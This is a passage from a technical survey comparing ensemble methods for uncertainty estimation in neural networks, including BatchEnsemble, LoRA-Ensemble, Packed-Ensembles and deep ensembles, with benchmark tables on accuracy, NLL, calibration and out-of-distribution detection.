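BatchEnsemble's low accuracy looks like a training problem. It was almost eight percentage points less accurate than the single network, even though the two are identical when every scaling factor is 1. Mühlematter and colleagues drew the factors from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.02. This changes each pretrained weight by about 20% at the start and may have damaged what the network had learned. They blame the multiplication itself, because it makes each member's gradient depend on the size of the shared weights. An additive version with rank-one matrices did better than BatchEnsemble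 on CIFAR-10 (91.7% against 88.5%), but still fell short of the single network's 92.8%.

Other tests show further limits to LoRA-Ensemble's advantage. On HAM10000 with two smaller transformers, the separately fine-tuned networks were more accurate (90.4% against 88.9%, and 91.5% against 90.4%), though less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and four members, LoRA-Ensemble reached 78.4% accuracy, barely above the single network's 78.0%, while a deep ensemble reached 81.6% with a lower ECE. On a large collection of species photographs, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 44.0% and ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.249 when the shared weights were trained along with the added weights. Mühlematter and colleagues suspect that the members then collapse into one solution.

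The results again depended on the starting values, here those of $A_k$. With a small spread, the members' additions stayed almost perfectly correlated and NLL on HAM10000 was 0.405. A spread 20 times as large lowered the average correlation to about 0.7 and NLL to 0.345, and doubling that spread changed little. The larger starting values may also improve each member individually, so diversity may not account for all of the gain.

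### Members made by pruning attention heads

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel on different relations between the pieces of the input. These are different from the output heads of a shared-backbone ensemble. Gabetni and colleagues build their "Hydra Ensembles", which are unrelated to Hydra, by removing different attention heads from three copies of a pretrained transformer. They fine-tune each copy separately, then merge the copies into one network by keeping each copy's remaining attention heads separate and averaging the other layers.

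One version removes the attention heads that matter least for the loss. Another, the "circuit" version, chooses which heads to keep using validation data meant for testing uncertainty. The image comparison is unusually useful because its deep ensemble consists of three separately pretrained transformers. AUROC is an average over several out-of-distribution datasets.

| Model | ImageNet: accuracy in % / NLL / AUROC | CIFAR-100: accuracy in % / NLL / AUROC |
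|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 / 0.71 / 0.844 | 92.15 / 0.25 / 0.855 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 / 0.65 / 0.855 | 93.52 / 0.22 / 0.861 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.53 / 0.72 / 0.843 | 92.19 / 0.26 / 0.863 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 80.68 / 0.71 / 0.842 | 92.14 / 0.26 / 0.858 |
| One pruned network (circuit) | 80.22 / 0.77 / 0.857 | 91.67 / 0.30 / 0.898 |
| Hydra Ensembles (circuit) | 80.88 / 0.74 / 0.863 | 92.11 / 0.28 / 0.894 |

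With three members, BatchEnsemble and LoRA-Ensemble had almost the same accuracy and NLL as a single network. The deep ensemble improved both measures on both datasets. BatchEnsemble did not hurt performance here, which supports the view that its poor results in the LoRA-Ensemble experiments came from how it was trained.

Hydra Ensembles detected OOD images better than the deep ensemble by AUROC, but its NLL was worse than a single network's. The detection gain seems to come mainly from the pruning, since a single pruned network had almost the same AUROC as the ensemble on ImageNet and a slightly higher one on CIFAR-100. The circuit method also selected its attention heads using uncertainty data that the other methods did not use.

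The same pattern appears without fine-tuning in a model that matches images to written labels. Across nine datasets, pruning and merging raised average accuracy from 73.65% to 74.00% and lowered ECE from 8.7% to 3.5%. AUROC on ImageNet's OOD sets rose from 0.708 to 0.768, and a single pruned network scored 0.769.

### Fine-tuned language models and shared pretraining

For text, both papers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With eight members, Mühlematter and colleagues found that separately fine-tuned networks were slightly more accurate than LoRA-Ensemble (93.2% against 92.7%) but had a higher (worse) NLL (0.234 against 0.208). With three members, Gabetni and colleagues found the fine-tuned networks better on both accuracy (93.0% against 92.9%) and NLL (0.24 against 0.28). In both papers, all members of the "deep ensemble" started from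 the same pretrained BERT. Neither text experiment included BatchEnsemble.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares all three methods on fine-tuned vision transformers. BatchEnsemble was reasonably accurate and calibrated on CIFAR-100 and flower photographs, but its calibration was very poor on photographs of cat and dog breeds. LoRA-Ensemble was the best method on CIFAR-100, but it and the deep ensemble also had a poor ECE on the breeds, which the paper links to the small number of training steps. Rankings from short fine-tuning runs may therefore change with longer ones.

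How much does a shared pretrained start cost? Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, address this with language models that predict the next piece of a text. They divide the avoidable loss of an average member in two. With $\bar L$ for the members' average NLL, $L_{\text{ens}}$ for the NLL of the combined prediction, and $E$ for the loss that no model could avoid,

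$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible as disagreement}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{shared by all members}}.$$

This is the counterpart of the squared-error identity. The second part includes mistakes that every model of a given size makes, which comparing ensemble members cannot reveal.

Disagreement between models and the error they share both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. In one family of public models, both followed power laws in the number of parameters, with exponents of −0.162 for disagreement and −0.240 for shared error. Ten times as many parameters would cut disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but disagreement makes up a larger share of their error. Disagreement was higher on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs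 than on ordinary web text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training, then continued on differently ordered data, to measure the effect of the shared training. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, again following a power law. The researchers infer that LoRA ensembles miss much of the diversity of separately trained models, because their members branch only after pretraining.

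This is compatible with the finding that LoRA members disagree more than fully fine-tuned copies do, because both share their pretraining. It also fits the ImageNet comparison, where separate pretraining distinguished the deep ensemble from LoRA-Ensemble and BatchEnsemble. Separate pretraining is usually too expensive for large language models, so an ensemble of fine-tuned copies will understate uncertainty about anything the models learned, or failed to learn, during their shared pretraining.

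## Comparisons at equal model size or computing budget

A deep ensemble of four networks has four times the parameters of one member and needs four times the computation. Most benchmarks compare it with a single member, so its lead may come partly from its size. Ovadia and colleagues tested a wider single network, which did no better on strongly corrupted images, but this is a weak control, and later studies used stricter ones.

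### Larger single networks that match an ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) whether a deep ensemble has any advantage over one larger network that performs equally well. They trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and built ensembles of four or five members. They also used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier work.

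The paper's test sets labeled out-of-distribution (OOD) keep the original classes, so they test distribution shift. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new images collected in the same way as the original test sets. CINIC-10 has the CIFAR-10 classes but takes its images from ImageNet. The rest contain artificially corrupted images.

Deep ensembles are usually said to be less confident on such images because their members disagree more there. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting each class's variance, as introduced earlier, into the members' average uncertainty and the disagreement between them, then summing each part over the classes.

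Disagreement and the members' own uncertainty both rose on shifted images, so Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. Disagreement was almost the same on both, which suggests that the shift itself had little effect on it. For example, an image that leaves the members moderately unsure produces about as much disagreement whether it comes from CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. The differences were mostly a few percent or not statistically significant, with occasional larger ones on artificial corruptions.

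Disagreement still adds to the ensemble's total uncertainty, but on these test sets it was little help in detecting a shift once the members' own uncertainty was known. Mucsányi and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet, where mutual information and average member entropy ranked images in much the same order. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

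They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower on CIFAR-10.1. With VGG-11 networks in the ensemble, the correlations were about 0.6. In each case, the gains were as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

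#### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Among single networks, accuracy on shifted images rises roughly linearly with accuracy on ordinary test images. A model is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted images than this trend predicts. Deep ensembles followed the same trend. For instance, the ResNet-18 ensemble and the wider network both classified 94.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and on the shifted set, CIFAR-10.1, they scored 86.1% and 86.3%.

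The result was the same with NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. Ordinary ECE was inconclusive because a single network's ECE on familiar images barely predicts its ECE on shifted ones. Ensembles that mixed different architectures were also no more robust.

Abe and colleagues state that BatchEnsemble, dropout and multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks are not effectively robust. But the 18 models they list for this check are all dropout or MIMO networks, so they do not test the claim for BatchEnsemble. The claim may well be true of BatchEnsemble, because its weights and training resemble those of a single network.

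#### What the result leaves open

The strongest reply to Abe and colleagues is that they matched the larger network to the ensemble by performance, not by parameters or FLOPs. Their results therefore show that a single network can replace an ensemble, but not that it can do so at equal size or compute. They accept this point, writing that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward and that the choice between the two may depend on the budget.

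The test sets are also limited because none contains inputs from unknown classes, where disagreement between members could matter more. When Steger and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on digits, its mutual information separated OOD images from ambiguous digits well. Individual members should be unsure about both OOD images and ambiguous digits, so their disagreement probably added information in that test.

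### Dividing a fixed number of parameters

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared one wide network with several narrower ones with the same total number of parameters. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so sixteen networks at a quarter of the width together have as many weights as one at full width. On CIFAR-100, a standard Wide ResNet-28-10 reached 80.6% accuracy, while sixteen narrow versions together reached 82.5%.

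Except at the smallest budgets, splitting helped for Wide ResNets and VGG networks on both CIFAR datasets, and for transformers that translated German into English. Whenever it improved the image networks' accuracy, it also improved their NLL after temperature scaling, so their probabilities were better too. The best number of members grew with the budget.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, explain the pattern with two rates of improvement. Suppose that, for one test input, the probability of the true class varies between training runs with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives the expected NLL of an ensemble:

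$$\text{NLL}_K \approx -\log \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}.$$

If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance, then $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.3$, and the second term is $0.125/K$. This term is 0.031 with four members and 0.008 with sixteen. Under this formula, four members always achieve three quarters of the gain of an infinite ensemble. In the experiments, the gain grew slightly more slowly than the $1/K$ term implies.

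A single network's NLL after temperature scaling also approaches a limit as the network grows, at a rate close to one over the square root of its size, so quadrupling the parameters roughly halves the distance to that limit. Extra width helps a small network more than extra ensemble members do, because the network is still far from the limit. Once a network is large, widening it gains little, but averaging over members still removes the variation between runs.

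These curves are regular enough to help plan how to split a budget. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks of each size, measured ensembles of one to four members, and extrapolated from the results. In most cases, the extrapolation predicted either the best split or the tested split nearest to it.

Splitting one network into an ensemble adds some time if the members run one after another. At four times the standard VGG size, an epoch took 42 seconds for one network and 64 for four, and prediction took 111 seconds for one and 132 for four. Running the members on separate machines would avoid this delay.

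#### Is the large network trained as well as it could be?

Splitting one large network into several smaller ones can look good because the large network is badly regularized. Lobacheva and colleagues raise this possibility, having found that ensembles got worse beyond a certain member size and that the effect was stronger without weight decay and dropout. Tuning the regularization for each size also shifted the best split towards fewer, larger image networks, but the advantage of splitting remained, even after a second round of tuning with a more careful search.

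*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) studies models that fit a linear layer to random, untrained features. It proves that when K such models split a fixed total number of features equally, the expected error is lowest at K = 1, provided that the weight penalty is optimally tuned. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that, for similar models, the difference between an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features becomes negligible as each member gets more features. It also reports that deep ensembles of real networks did about as well as larger single networks with the same number of parameters.

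That supports Abe and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the two-point gain on CIFAR-100. The theorems leave out feature learning, which real networks do, and separate networks may learn different features. The evidence does not show how much of the gain comes from these differences and how much from imperfect tuning of the large network.

#### Language models at equal budgets

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained K language models that differed only in their random seed and averaged their logits. With limited training data, ensembles of smaller models reached a lower loss than one model with the same total number of parameters. The loss also approached a lower limit as members were added than it did as a single model was made larger. The random-feature theorem gives the opposite result for its simpler models.

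Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compare an ensemble of K models, each with N parameters and trained on D tokens (pieces of text), with a single larger model in two ways. In the first, the single model has KN parameters and trains on the same tokens, so its training and prediction take about as much compute as the ensemble's. The second assumes that training compute is divided optimally between model size and data, both for each ensemble member and for the single model. For the same total training compute, the single model then has $\sqrt{K}N$ parameters and trains on $\sqrt{K}D$ tokens. For K = 4, that means twice the parameters and twice the data of each ensemble member, and each prediction takes half as much compute as the ensemble's.

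In both comparisons, the gap in loss between ensembles and larger single models generally narrows. This fits the finding that, as models grow, disagreement among ensemble members shrinks more slowly than their shared error, so averaging removes a growing share of the avoidable loss.

Both studies measure loss but not calibration or OOD detection, and both train every member from scratch. The results may not carry over to ensembles of copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes such copies as usually too similar for ensembling to help much.

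### How many separate networks is a cheaper method worth?

A gain of 0.02 in NLL means little by itself, because it may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, convert such gains into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method with K members is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

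$$\text{DEE}(K) = \min\bigl\{\ell \ge 1 : \text{NLL}_{\text{deep}}(\ell) \le \text{NLL}_{\text{method}}(K)\bigr\}.$$

Both NLLs are averages after temperature scaling, and linear interpolation between whole numbers of networks allows fractional scores. If deep ensembles of two and three networks have NLLs of 0.80 and 0.76, a method with an NLL of 0.77 scores 2.75. The score cannot fall below 1, even for a method that is worse than a single network.

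Ashukha and colleagues applied the score to several methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each extra prediction took a full pass through a network, so DEE divided by K measures how efficiently a method uses compute at prediction time. Many methods needed dozens of passes to match a few separate networks. Dropout and other methods that add random noise around one solution did worst. Snapshot ensembles, which collect networks from several cycles of one training run, ranked second to deep ensembles, and on the CIFAR sets their DEE kept growing almost in proportion to K.

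On ImageNet, averaging a single network's predictions over randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image is much simpler than a deep ensemble and performed nearly as well with the same number of forward passes. A comparison that gives a deep ensemble four passes and a single network one therefore omits a strong baseline.

The study did not include BatchEnsemble or output heads on a shared backbone. CIFAR-10 results from Zamyatin and colleagues allow a rough estimate for BatchEnsemble. NLL was 0.237 for one network, 0.152 for a deep ensemble of four and 0.230 for BatchEnsemble with four members. If the deep ensemble's NLL falls as $1/K$, BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble of about 1.07 networks. These NLLs are not temperature-scaled, so the true number could differ. Results from 2020, in which BatchEnsemble came closer to a deep ensemble, would give a higher estimate.

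#### Comparing probabilities at the right temperature

Ashukha and colleagues insist on temperature scaling because NLL depends strongly on how confident a model is overall. They warn that comparing NLLs without it can produce an arbitrary ranking.

Giving each member of an ImageNet deep ensemble a different random crop and flip of the image raised accuracy but worsened NLL. After temperature scaling, the same ensemble had a better NLL than the plain one. To fit the temperature fairly, the test set was split randomly in half, with the temperature fitted on one half and NLL measured on the other. The halves were then swapped, and the results were averaged over five such splits.

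They also advise against ranking methods by ECE, because its estimate is biased by an amount that can differ between models and it uses only the largest probability in each prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrowed once the individual members were properly calibrated.

Much of the evidence on BatchEnsemble and shared backbones consists of ECE and NLL measured without temperature scaling, so some of those rankings could change if temperature scaling were applied. This caveat applies to in-distribution data, the only kind Ashukha and colleagues studied. Under distribution shift, it is also useful to know how a method behaves without a refitted temperature.

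### Small separate networks against shared weights

Packed-Ensembles, the method of Laurent and colleagues, uses grouped convolutions to split one network into K small independent ones. A factor $\alpha$ widens them to make up for their small size, and a further division into $\gamma$ groups thins out the connections within each member. Relative to one ordinary network, the number of weights in a layer is

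$$\frac{\alpha^2}{K\gamma}.$$

With K = 4, $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the whole ensemble is as large as one network. With $\gamma = 2$, its layers have half as many weights.

Each table cell lists results for the single network, BatchEnsemble, Packed-Ensembles and the deep ensemble, in that order. All ensembles have four members, and results are averaged over five runs. The OOD images come from SVHN, and the detection score is the maximum softmax probability.

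| Network and dataset | Accuracy in % | NLL | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 / 92.9 / 94.3 / 95.1 | 0.238 / 0.257 / 0.178 / 0.156 | 0.897 / 0.878 / 0.913 / 0.913 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 / 93.9 / 95.9 / 96.0 | 0.211 / 0.255 / 0.137 / 0.136 | 0.919 / 0.913 / 0.952 / 0.947 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 95.6 / 96.2 / 95.8 | 0.200 / 0.206 / 0.133 / 0.143 | 0.932 / 0.925 / 0.965 / 0.960 |
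| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.1 / 71.2 / 76.4 / 78.2 | 1.016 / 1.236 / 0.858 / 0.800 | 0.795 / 0.754 / 0.798 / 0.824 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 / 66.6 / 81.2 / 80.9 | 0.905 / 1.788 / 0.703 / 0.713 | 0.779 / 0.746 / 0.817 / 0.808 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 82.3 / 83.9 / 82.5 | 0.963 / 0.835 / 0.678 / 0.903 | 0.642 / 0.782 / 0.732 / 0.679 |

Packed-Ensembles beat the single network on all three measures in every row, with no more multiply-adds and about the same number of parameters or fewer. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, they matched the deep ensemble with 16% of its parameters. They fell furthest behind the deep ensemble with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where Laurent and colleagues think the network is too small to divide. This agrees with the finding that splitting helps only above a certain budget.

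BatchEnsemble was less accurate than the single network in four of the six rows, although it used four times the multiply-adds. On this evidence, dividing the weights among separate small networks works better than sharing one large set. But the size of some accuracy drops suggests that BatchEnsemble was poorly trained here. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was almost 12 points below the single network's with ResNet-50 but two points above with the Wide ResNet. Poor training is plausible because BatchEnsemble is sensitive to its starting values and Laurent and colleagues invented the competing method.

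The last row also shows why temperature scaling is needed. The deep ensemble was more accurate than the single network and had a better NLL, but its ECE was worse, at 0.229 against 0.156. An ECE that high in an ensemble of accurate networks probably means that its confidence is too high or too low overall, which fitting a single temperature could largely correct.

Splitting a standard ResNet-50 barely improved accuracy on ImageNet. With $\alpha = 3$, which by the formula makes the layers 2.25 times as large, Packed-Ensembles reached 77.9%, compared with 77.8% for the single network and 79.2% for the deep ensemble. When a wider ResNet-50 was split without changing the total size, Packed-Ensembles reached 81.3%, compared with 80.2% for the single network and 82.1% for the deep ensemble. Packed-Ensembles detected images of textures better than the deep ensemble in both cases, with an AUROC of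 0.88 against 0.83 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.88 against 0.86 for the wider one. Both ensembles used mutual information as the score.

#### Searching for better heads

Shared-backbone ensembles raise another budget question, which is how to design the heads. Narayanan, Zela and colleagues (2021) automated this choice in *Multi-headed Neural Ensemble Search*. They kept most of a Wide ResNet-40-2 as the backbone and used a search algorithm to design three heads, each with its own structure. The training loss added the loss of the averaged prediction to the heads' separate losses. During the search, an extra term rewarded designs whose predictions differed.

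On CIFAR-100, they compared the result with two searches that train every ensemble member separately. One combines networks with different architectures, and the other, hyper-deep ensembles, combines networks with different training settings.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Search time (GPU hours) | Error in % | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, varied architecture | 4.0 | 15.2 | 19.75 ± 0.27 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
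| Separate networks, varied settings | 4.2 | 28.7 | 20.11 ± 0.18 | 0.019 ± 0.003 |
| Heads on one backbone | 2.7 | 5.0 | 19.65 ± 0.09 | 0.017 ± 0.001 |

The heads matched the separate networks on error, had a slightly lower ECE, and took at most a third of the search time. They used only about a third fewer parameters because these heads are large. If each separate network were the same size as the backbone with one head, that head would contain about half of the network's weights.

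Almost all the multi-headed ensembles, even those with randomly chosen head designs, had a lower ECE than a deep ensemble of three networks. This result is more favorable to shared backbones than most image results, but it covers only familiar images, and ECE is a poor basis for ranking methods. Narayanan and colleagues report neither OOD detection nor how much the trained heads disagree.

The search also became less useful as the number of heads grew. The average ensemble improved with more heads, but different head designs performed increasingly alike, so searching gained little beyond about five heads. In larger ensembles, the gradient-based search methods performed worse than random search, probably because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of heads.
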